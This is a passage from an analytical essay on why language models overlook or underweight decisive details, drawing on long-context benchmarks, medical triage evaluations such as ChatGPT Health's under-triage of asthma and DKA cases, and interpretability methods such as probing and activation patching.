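In the earliest long-input tests, a model had to retrieve an unusual sentence hidden in unrelated text. A model can pass these tests by looking for words that the question and the sentence share. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes that overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the relevant sentence, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A changed account number poses a similar problem, because a clerk who asks "Should I pay this?" doesn't mention the account number.

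Other tests surround the right passage with near copies. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes one called MRCR, in which the user makes the same request several times in a long conversation and the model must reproduce one particular reply. Matching words cannot identify that reply because every candidate matches equally well.

Leading models now accept up to a million tokens, but that limit is a weak guide to how well they use them. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, on inputs of about 128,000 tokens. The leading models did quite well on several of the basic tasks, but all scores fell sharply as the researchers made the tasks harder. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) likewise argues that length alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

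Models have tended to retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long input than from either end. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) examined 11 benchmarks and found that retrieval tests usually control for the position of the information, but reasoning tests rarely do. A low score on a reasoning test may therefore reflect where a relevant fact appeared in the input.

A wrong answer about a long document can mean that the model never found the detail, or that it found the detail and gave it too little weight. If f is the chance of finding it, u the chance of a correct answer once found, and g the chance of a correct answer without it, then

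accuracy = f × u + (1 − f) × g

If g is zero, a model that finds the detail 60% of the time and always uses it scores 60%. So does a model that always finds the detail but uses it 60% of the time. A better search tool would help only the first model.

Requiring a model to cite its evidence can help separate failures to find a detail from failures to use it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa so that the model must answer a question and cite the sentence that supports its answer, with inputs of up to a million characters. A correct citation with a wrong answer suggests that the model found the detail but failed to use it. The paper attributes the difficulty mainly to retrieval. However, citations, like written reasons, are imperfect evidence of what influenced an answer.

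Models can also fail to use details they have retrieved from long inputs. Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer inputs lower accuracy even when retrieval is perfect. Extra reasoning should help more with this kind of failure than with failures to retrieve the detail. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) explains this in terms of attention: written steps can pass a detail on to the answer only if the model picked it up while writing at least one of them.

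For the invoice, a simple check is to ask the assistant for the account numbers on the new invoice and the old ones. If it can't produce them from a long file, it has a retrieval problem. If it quotes both correctly and still recommends payment, shortening the file is unlikely to be enough.

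## Danger signs in medical cases

In medicine, the decisive detail is often a danger sign, a finding that means an otherwise ordinary complaint should be treated as an emergency. Doctors and nurses triage patients, or sort them by urgency. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than a patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more. Over-triage usually wastes a few hours, but under-triage can kill the patient. The formula used for the invoice therefore implies that a model should send some patients to an emergency department even when they probably don't need it.

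mARC-QA was an early test of decisive details in medicine. Its scores, about 50% for the best models and 66% for physicians, are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from around the end of 2024, but the wrong answers are still instructive. In the question about the patient with no brain, GPT-4o took an abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) as a sign of possible bleeding, although the missing brain also explains the EEG. The right choice was to ask for more history, because the question doesn't say how long the patient had been lethargic. GPT-4o answered as if the missing brain had no effect, though the usual link between these symptoms and bleeding could also have outweighed it.

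Some errors on the test had causes other than a familiar answer. Kim and colleagues report that three models with extra medical training scored close to zero because their reasoning strayed from the question.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on 30 clinical scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 cases 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced barriers to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms.

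ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians independently set the correct level, and for half of the cases they accepted two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer:

| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
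| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 came from four cases, which were two versions each of an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The errors were very unevenly distributed:

| Emergency | Under-triaged with test results | Under-triaged with symptoms only |
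|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The asthma patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. People usually breathe fast during an attack, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health called the raised level "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then wrote that the "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

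This looks like a clear case of stating a detail and then discounting it. One of the two reasons is sound, because speaking in full sentences is evidence against imminent collapse. The remark about proof sets the wrong standard, because the patient should go to an emergency department once the risk passes a fairly low threshold, even if respiratory failure is unproven. A model could make that mistake even if it estimated the risk accurately, by giving too little weight to the harm of missing an emergency.

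In 5 of 32 responses to DKA cases, ChatGPT Health recognised the condition but called it early or mild and recommended outpatient care. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it confused DKA, an emergency by definition, with ordinary high blood sugar. But it sent the patient to the emergency department in the other 27 responses, so missing knowledge is at most part of the explanation.

In 128 responses, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage any of four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). It could also use decisive details that showed a case was less urgent. Given only the symptoms of a viral sore throat, it over-triaged the case in 13 of 16 responses. When the prompt added a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, it never did.

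A reviewer quoted in the study's published *Peer Review File* attributed the errors at both extremes to training data, in which very mild and very severe cases may be less common. Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted this as a possible explanation. It doesn't fit all of their results, because sore throats are a common topic and a stroke is as extreme as an asthma attack. A better version of the idea is that text about stroke nearly always treats it as an emergency, while most text about asthma and diabetes concerns routine care, although nobody has counted such text to check.

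Details with little or no relevance to the case also affected the responses. When friends or family played down the symptoms, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses to the ambiguous cases, compared with 3.3% otherwise, but nearly all of the shifted answers were still acceptable. More worryingly, when the prompt described only the symptoms of a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. A separate filter may control the banner, so this result may reveal little about how the model itself reasons.

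The 52% under-triage rate comes mostly from asthma, which accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Another reviewer noted that varying race, sex and circumstances hardly changed the output, so the researchers had not really tested the system 960 times. The emergency result is closer to one finding about asthma and another about DKA than to 64 independent trials.

### A retest in different formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and they used only one of the 16 variations of each case. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies in that variation, so 25% is a fairer comparison for their results than 52%.

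The original prompt demanded a single letter, banned clarifying questions and told the model to use only the information given. Fraile Navarro and colleagues kept the facts of each case and varied the wording and the form of the answer. The table shows how many responses recommended going to the emergency department immediately:

| Emergency | Original prompt | Patient's style, free answer | Patient's style, single letter |
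|---|---|---|---|
| DKA with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with test results | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Overall rate of under-triage | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Two language models graded the free answers. The counts for free answers are the first grader's, and the overall rate uses both.

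The free answers were safer than the 50% suggests. For DKA with symptoms only, models typically wrote that this looked like DKA and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible. A patient without a meter would therefore need to go immediately. The four-level scale had no place for a conditional plan, and the graders scored only the main recommendation, so they recorded this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours.

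However, the effect of the format isn't consistent. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-form answers and in none of the 25 answers where it had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The models generated new responses for each format, so the experiments can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it.

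The two teams also disagree about the correct answer for asthma. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for these emergencies. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team did not think immediate emergency care was the only defensible advice for a patient who could speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. Excluding the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 5 of 32 emergency responses, or 16%. Its explanations are still good examples of a danger sign stated and then discounted, but doctors disagree about whether the asthma advice was wrong.

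### From near-total failure to perfect scores

*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) reports the worst result. Harada gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of symptoms in Japanese and asked it to choose one of ten actions, from resting at home to calling an ambulance. In cases with danger signs, it chose too mild an action in 99.7% to 100% of responses, depending on the settings. It most often chose self-care for a sudden severe headache, for swollen lips with throat discomfort, and for bleeding that would not stop.

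GPT-4o mini made no serious error in either direction on mild and moderate cases, but Harada's limits for those cases allowed anything from rest to a clinic visit. A program that always answered "self-care" would therefore have a perfect record on them and fail every case with a danger sign. GPT-4o mini's results were almost exactly the same, so the danger signs seem to have had little effect on the action it chose.

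The model also filled in other fields, where it often wrote that the person should act immediately. The danger signs therefore probably did register, but without changing the recommended action enough. Alternatively, because the model was instructed to behave as a layperson rather than a clinician, it may have chosen what an ordinary person would do instead of what the person should do. The audit also had only six urgent scenarios, and Harada set the acceptable actions from published literature without having clinicians judge each case. It is weak evidence about how a model advises patients when asked.

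*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) reports a milder gap between recognition and urgency. In all 20 runs of one case, a triage tool named meningitis but put the patient at the second-highest of five urgency levels, when the recorded level was the highest. This may not be a reasoning error, because the top level is meant for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, and suspected meningitis alone doesn't establish that need.

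Other recent tests found few or no missed emergencies. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* (2026), Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues gave three chatbots 20 invented calls from cancer patients, and all three recognised all 12 urgent ones. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5%.

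*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding of these tests. It has 50 cases in ten categories, such as a twisted testicle or an inability to urinate. Every category includes both emergencies and cases that can wait, so a model couldn't succeed by reacting to the name of a condition. Some cases contained misleading reassurance from the patient or family. Six models answered each case three times, and four never missed an emergency.

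Recognising every emergency is easy for a model that treats everything as one, so the results need the same check as the car-wash question. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, illustrate the problem with 1,057 recorded conversations between nurses and patients in Korean emergency departments. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 91% of the urgent patients but also classed 77% of the others as urgent. Selectivity, the difference between the two rates, can be calculated for all four tests:

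| Test | Model | Urgent cases treated as urgent | Other cases treated as urgent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urology cases | DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Urology cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 4% | 0.96 |
| Urology cases | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 0% | 0.93 |
| Cancer patients' calls | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Cancer patients' calls | Gemini Flash 3.6 | 100% | 38% | 0.63 |
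| Korean conversations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 11% | 0.57 |
| Korean conversations | GPT-4.1 | 81% | 57% | 0.24 |
| Korean conversations | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 77% | 0.14 |
| Japanese self-triage | GPT-4o mini | under 1% | 0% | about 0 |

The tests define urgency differently, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The Korean task was the hardest because the researchers had excluded the most critical patients and the models saw no vital signs. Some apparent false alarms may have been correct. Physicians rechecked 50 of the nurses' ratings and disagreed with four, each time judging the patient more urgent than the nurse had.

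Cai and colleagues provide the best evidence that language models can act on danger signs. Current models can distinguish emergencies from similar but milder cases almost perfectly when the case is clearly written. Their advice can still be unsafe in other ways, and urologists judged 28 of 900 responses (3.1%) to contain a dangerous error.

### Diagnosing before the evidence arrives

All of these tests give the model a prepared prompt or conversation, but patients who type their own questions may leave out the danger sign. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which a model gave accurate triage advice when it received the full case. Accuracy dropped sharply when members of the public supplied the information, partly because they left things out. A model can guard against this by asking questions and waiting to give advice until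 it has enough information.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested whether models wait for enough evidence before choosing a diagnosis. They divided 1,050 published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and revealed them one at a time. After each observation, the model could wait for the next one or end the case by choosing one of ten possible diagnoses. Three other language models had marked the point in each case where the evidence first ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses.

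All nine models in the study often chose a diagnosis before that point. Seven of them could also write out their reasoning first, and this made them much less patient. The table shows four of the seven:

| Model | Early diagnoses, reasoning off | Early diagnoses, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
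| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

Accuracy covers only the cases in which the model gave a diagnosis. Random guessing among ten options would give 10%, so Qwen3-32B did only slightly better than chance with reasoning on.

The models could have solved many of these cases by waiting. Feng and colleagues took the cases that each model had answered early, blocked any diagnosis until the evidence was sufficient, and then let the model decide freely. Accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. The models made these errors by answering before the decisive observation was in the input, so the errors fall outside the three places where a model can lose a detail.

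The test's standard for waiting is strict. Doctors often treat a probable condition before they have excluded every alternative, because in a real emergency waiting can harm the patient. In this test, waiting had no downside unless the model never answered, so an early diagnosis had no advantage. Some models made the opposite error and failed to commit to a diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.8 gave none in 59.8% of cases, even after seeing all the evidence.

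In another experiment in the study, the researchers inserted either a weak or a strong version of an observation that supported a wrong diagnosis. The strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one. It shifted the models towards the wrong diagnosis even when they already had sufficient evidence. This suggests that misleading observations can outweigh decisive ones, though some loss of confidence is reasonable, since a careful doctor would also reconsider after a strong finding that pointed elsewhere.

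### When a new fact leaves the diagnosis wrong

In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026), models gathered the evidence themselves. In the main experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 read a patient's first complaint and made six requests for information, such as a question about the patient's history or a blood test. After each request, a new call to the model diagnosed the patient from the facts collected so far. The analysis covers 181 cases that the model had diagnosed correctly when given all the facts at once, so it had the necessary medical knowledge.

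A new fact arrived 330 times when the current diagnosis was wrong, and the diagnosis stayed wrong 272 times, or 82%. This sounds like stubbornness, but most of the new facts were not decisive. The model had also seen each complete case, without the diagnosis, and ranked the six most useful facts. Ling reports results for these ranks, and subtracting them from the total gives the last row:

| Usefulness of the new fact | Times it arrived after a wrong diagnosis | Diagnosis still wrong |
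|---|---|---|
| Most useful | 38 | 15 (39%) |
| Second or third | 53 | 33 (62%) |
| Fourth to sixth | 68 | 58 (85%) |
| Outside the top six | 171 | 166 (97%) |

More than half of the facts were outside the top six, and a doctor would not usually change a diagnosis because of a minor fact. When the model received the most useful fact, it corrected itself more often than not. The larger problem was that in 65% of cases, the model had not obtained that fact after six requests.

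Each diagnosis came from a new call that could not see the previous ones, so sticking to an earlier answer doesn't explain why the wrong diagnoses persisted either. In Zeng and Zhang's experiment, by contrast, the prompt contained the model's earlier estimate.

A 22-year-old man had a swollen, painful ring finger. DeepSeek diagnosed skin and joint infections. Its requests hadn't revealed that the finger had caught in another player's jersey or that he couldn't bend the fingertip. Given those two facts, it correctly diagnosed a torn tendon. Some of the failures to find evidence were caused by the simulated patient, a simple program that matched each request to a stored fact by comparing words. When the model requested information about fever and any injury, the program returned nothing, and when it requested a blood count, the program returned a blood pressure reading. Offering the model a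 fixed menu of requests didn't improve its accuracy after three requests, but the menu used the same matching program.

Ling also tested whether supplying a missing fact would correct the diagnosis. In 114 cases with a wrong diagnosis after three requests, he added the most useful fact to those already collected. This corrected 19 diagnoses, compared with 6 when he added another fact from the same case. In a later version of the test, with a partly different set of cases, the added fact corrected 45 of 95 diagnoses, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

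The 114 cases include the study's clearest evidence that the model can be given a decisive fact and still get the answer wrong. In 53 of them, the model made the correct diagnosis from just the first complaint and the added fact. When the prompt also contained the facts from the first three requests, it was right in only 18 of those 53. The 35 errors suggest that the additional facts outweighed the decisive one, since the model diagnosed the same cases correctly without them. Ling chose this comparison after seeing the results, and repeated calls sometimes give different answers, so the finding needs a separate test.

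### Written explanations as evidence

ChatGPT Health's remarks about carbon dioxide seem to show where the detail was lost, but a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. An explanation written after the model chooses a letter cannot have influenced the choice. Even steps written before the answer may have little effect on it. A detail can also affect an answer without appearing in the explanation, as may have happened in some of the car-wash answers.

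The DKA responses show why it is risky to assume that a model's stated reasons explain its advice. All 16 responses to the version with test results concerned the same laboratory values. When ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department, it wrote that DKA can worsen quickly. In some of the responses that recommended waiting, it wrote that the patient's potassium and creatinine were reassuring or that he was not severely unstable. It could have given either kind of reason every time, so neither alone can explain why the advice differed. The cause must be something that varied, such as the patient's description, the family's remarks or randomness in the model's choice of words.

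In the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in 1 of 16 responses without the test results and in 3 of 16 with them. The results as a whole therefore had little effect, even though the explanation singled out one of them, carbon dioxide, as a warning. The carbon dioxide may have had almost no influence on the choice, or less alarming results, such as an oxygen saturation of 93% to 94%, may have cancelled its effect. A paired test that changed only the carbon dioxide would distinguish these possibilities.

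Asking a model for its confidence is no more dependable. Ling asked for the probability of each possible diagnosis and found that repeating the question with identical evidence often changed which diagnosis the model rated most likely. He therefore treats the probabilities as answers to a question, not measurements of the model's beliefs. In *ELICITED* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they severely under-triaged a patient. This drop could serve as a warning, but other models made such errors with no drop in confidence.

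Researchers can test whether written reasoning influences a model's answer by changing that reasoning. For the asthma patient, they could delete the sentence about proof, leave the warning about carbon dioxide, and let the model continue. If it then recommended the emergency department much more often, discounting the warning would have contributed to the error. If the advice stayed the same, the deleted sentence probably justified a choice that other parts of the input had already determined.

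## What happens inside the model

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may never have worked out that the car must be there, or it may have worked this out and still given the ordinary answer. Tang favors the second explanation for the errors on BrainBench, arguing that models know a car must be present to be washed but fail to activate that knowledge. However, BrainBench records only answers, which can't distinguish the two explanations because the model answers "walk" in both cases.

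In their distance experiments, Li and colleagues found that the errand lowered the log-odds of walking even where the model still chose to walk. The errand therefore had some effect, but the words "wash my car" could favour "drive" by simple association, even in a model that never infers why the car is needed. To find out what a model computes from a detail, researchers have to examine the numbers inside it.

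### Probes, intermediate layers and patching

A language model processes text in layers. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer reads this list and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the log-odds of the first token against the second.

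Probing tests whether activations contain particular information. A researcher records activations from many prompts, labels each prompt (car needed or car not needed) and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label. If it predicts the labels of new prompts accurately, the activations differ systematically between the two groups. The model may not use that difference, a doubt that also applies to Vo and colleagues' leg-counting probe. A probe may also detect something other than what the researcher intended. If the prompts without the constraint all mention gift cards, the probe can succeed by detecting gift cards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network.

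The logit lens applies the model's final conversion directly to an earlier layer's activations, without a classifier. This shows which answer would score highest if processing stopped at that layer. If "drive" led in the middle layers and "walk" overtook it later, that would suggest that the detail had registered and then been outweighed. But earlier layers may store information in a form that the final conversion misreads. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) use the method in *Competition of Mechanisms* and acknowledge that it can mislead, especially in early layers.

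Activation patching can test causes by changing activations and measuring the effect. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher records the activations from the first prompt, then reruns the second prompt, replacing the activations at one token and one layer with the recorded ones. If the output shifts towards "Paris", those activations were enough to carry the difference between the prompts; otherwise, the relevant information was somewhere else.

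### A pair that differs in one word

One of the CORE-100 pairs, by Li and colleagues, changes only the word "couch" to "lamp". A person can carry a lamp but needs another way to move a couch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recommends carrying both, and that the log-odds of the other option over carrying are −3 for the lamp and −1 for the couch. The answers are the same, but the log-odds are higher by 2 for the couch.

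The researcher copies activations from the couch prompt into the lamp prompt, one place at a time, and calculates how much of the difference each copy restores:

R = (M after patching − M for lamp) ÷ (M for couch − M for lamp)

| Where the researcher patches | M after patching | Recovery R |
|---|---|---|
| The word "lamp", early layer | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| A later word, middle layer | −2.2 | 0.4 |
| Another later word, middle layer | −3.0 | 0 |
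| The last token, final layer | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The results in the first and last rows are almost guaranteed. In an early layer, the activations at "lamp" represent little besides the word itself, so replacing them is much like editing the prompt. In the final layer, the activations at the last token already contain the answer, so patching them copies the answer. The second row is more informative because it shows that some of the couch's influence passes through a later word.

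Even complete recovery only brings the score to −1, so the model would still recommend carrying. The patch traces the couch's influence but doesn't explain why that influence is too small. If M were the same for both prompts, R would be undefined because its denominator would be zero. This form of patching can therefore trace a detail whose influence is too small, but it can't locate one that has no effect on M.

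### A remembered fact against the prompt

Early studies of this competition used prompts that contradicted a fact the model had memorised. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They made about 63,000 prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. They mainly used Pythia models, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each name appeared in it.

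The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the models gave its real capital. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, also relied more on memory. Both results fit the frequency account. But the models were less likely to repeat the false capital when that city was common in the training text, which a simple preference for frequent words would not explain. Perhaps the models had learned enough about a city like London to be less likely to place it in Poland. Similarly, fame seemed to help models rule out the wrong scientist in TrapQA.

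Yu and colleagues then measured how much each attention head raised the score of the real capital relative to the false one. In Pythia-1.4B, one of the 384 heads strongly favoured the real capital. When they multiplied that head's output by −0.7, which reversed its effect, answers giving the prompt's city rose from 26% to 86%, answers giving the real capital fell from 43% to 4%, and the influence of frequency disappeared. The model therefore had access to the prompt's city in most of the cases where it had originally answered with something else.

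The head's output mainly promoted geographical words, and the head was not a general switch between memory and prompt. Amplifying it raised the share of real capitals to only 50%. On a broader set of facts, reversing it produced more invalid answers and fewer of both expected answers.

Ortu and colleagues used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, scored the true answer higher than the prompt's answer in only 4% of cases, compared with 30% for Pythia-6.9B. In GPT-2 small, two attention heads supplied about 70% of the total effect against the prompt's answer. Both attended to that answer ("Google" in the example) and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of the true answer ("Apple").

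Multiplying these heads' attention to the contrary word by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%. This is good evidence that a model can override information it has registered, because these heads had to attend to the contrary word to suppress it.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce these results in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. The original prompts were supposed to cover only facts that each model knew, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After correcting this, Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed the main findings for both models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised, and support for the fact was spread across many of them. More than half of the original data concerned vehicles or electronics,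 and changing the attention weights in GPT-2 small had little effect for subjects that were rare in that data.

They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The contrary word then scored much lower, which suggests that the models had partly been copying the earlier sentence.

These experiments show how a model's memory competes with its prompt, but the prompts have no clearly correct answer. A model that says "Warsaw" after reading that Poland's capital is London may be sensibly rejecting a false statement.

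Many models have memorised famous riddles word for word. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the parts of a 125-million-parameter model that produce memorised text. The parts that could start a memorised passage could also continue it, but some parts could only continue one. If models recite riddles in the same way, the point where a model begins the familiar solution may deserve the most study.

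### Words with temporary meanings

In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) gave models a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", then asked for a word related to "doctor". The definition calls for "forest", while the usual meaning suggests "hospital". A control prompt replaced "doctor" with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class".

Gemma-2-2B-Instruct preferred "forest" in both prompts, but the log-odds for "forest" fell from 16.8 in the control to 8.0 with "doctor". The familiar meaning weakened the preference for the correct answer without changing the choice, so an accuracy test would have missed the effect. The average effect was in the same direction in all 11 models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters.

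Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred the familiar associate when there was no redefinition. A stronger preference went with a greater loss for three of the four types of redefinition, but there was no clear relation when the prompt redefined a word as its opposite, as in "small means big". Across all four types, after adjusting for word frequency and other factors, each extra log-odds unit of preference went with only about 0.11 units more loss.

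The patching experiment used only such opposites, in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Wang copied activations from the control into the conflicting prompt at three words: the defined word, its new meaning, and the defined word's later appearance in the question. Copying all three restored 92% to 106% of the lost log-odds. Some of this recovery is unsurprising, because two of the three words differ between the prompts, and replacing their activations is nearly the same as replacing the words. But the new meaning is the same word in both prompts, and including it raised recovery by 11 to 36 percentage points over the best pair of positions.

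Wang then took the activations for the new meaning from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases. These failed patches still lowered the familiar answer's score, but they lowered the correct answer's score even more. So a model can choose the familiar answer because the correct answer's score is too low, and suppressing the familiar answer may not help. The two items usually had different correct answers, which probably explains some of the drop, as Wang acknowledges.

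### Conflicting meanings in code

Code offers an even firmer standard, since a program's output depends on its instructions and not on what its comments say. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, released in July 2026, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions. In the first, the names and comments matched the code. The second had a misleading name or comment, for example with "odd" in place of "even". The third kept the original wording but changed the code, for example from 0 to 1. Four open models predicted what each function would return:

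| Model | Correct, matching version | Correct, misleading wording | Correct, changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Many of the wrong answers matched what the wording suggested. The error rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary programming, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair of versions only if it misled at least one of the four models.

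The models also wrote tests for the functions, and conflicts lowered the share of correct tests by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. In some settings, up to 15% of the tests used inputs for which the code and the wording imply the same result. These tests pass, so they wouldn't alert a programmer to the conflict.

Patching showed where the changed word affected the predicted output. Recovery was almost complete at the changed word around layer 2 and at the final token around layers 23 to 26, as in the first and last rows of the couch example. Around layers 10 and 11, a few other words carried part of the difference, with a median recovery of 0.52. Half of the runs had no more than one such word.

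In an example from Qwen2.5 7B, the changed word was "odd" and the later word was the 0 in the code's test for even numbers. The misleading word had therefore altered the activations at the code. This suggests that the model used the wording to interpret the code, instead of interpreting the two separately and choosing between them at the end. One example is weak evidence, but researchers could test the idea on the other pairs.

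Abdelsalam and colleagues left out pairs whose two versions gave almost the same score, because recovery is unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. That rule is sound, but it excludes the cases in which changing the code had no effect. The study therefore describes how a detail influences the output when it does, but can't be used to estimate how often a detail has no influence.

### Probing and patching everyday constraints

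In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues applied these methods to questions like the car-wash one. They trained probes to distinguish prompts where the constraint applied from prompts where it had been removed. On scenarios not used in training, the probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with the model's preference for the correct answer, with rank correlations of 0.13 and 0.22.

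The researchers then took activations from a prompt that stated the constraint outright and copied them into the prompt that left it unstated. They replaced the activations at the last token, in the layer where the probe worked best:

| Model | Prompt receiving the patch | Log-odds of correct answer before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint applies | 1.40 | 7.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint removed | 1.66 | 0.82 |
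| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint applies | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint removed | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models encode the constraint, but that it doesn't reliably influence their decisions. In their view, the patch repairs this connection in Qwen3-14B, while GPT-OSS-20B has the information but doesn't use it.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The study seems to use the older pairs from the Heuristic Override Benchmark, and a later audit found that only 4 of 100 such pairs were close enough to count as minimal pairs. The probes may therefore have detected differences in wording.

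The Qwen3-14B effect is real, but the copied activations came from a prompt that stated the constraint. They show that the model can use the constraint when the prompt states it, which the behavioural tests had already suggested. They don't show that the model had worked out the constraint itself. The activations also came from layer 27 of about 40, so they may have already contained the answer. The small change when the constraint was removed is evidence against simple copying of an answer. A patch from an unrelated scenario would be a better check, but the paper mentions this control without reporting a result.

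The lack of an effect in GPT-OSS-20B is hard to interpret. It is a reasoning model, and the researchers measured its preference before it had written any reasoning steps. At that point its log-odds were 0.49, or about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the correct answer, although 76.5% of its written answers were correct. The paper doesn't give the log-odds for the prompt that states the constraint. If they were also close to zero, there was almost nothing for the patch to transfer.

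CORE-100's human-validated pairs would avoid the wording problem, but Li and colleagues make claims only about behaviour on that test set, and nobody appears to have published a patching study on it. The couch and lamp prompts would be a natural place to start one.

### Sparse autoencoders and rare details

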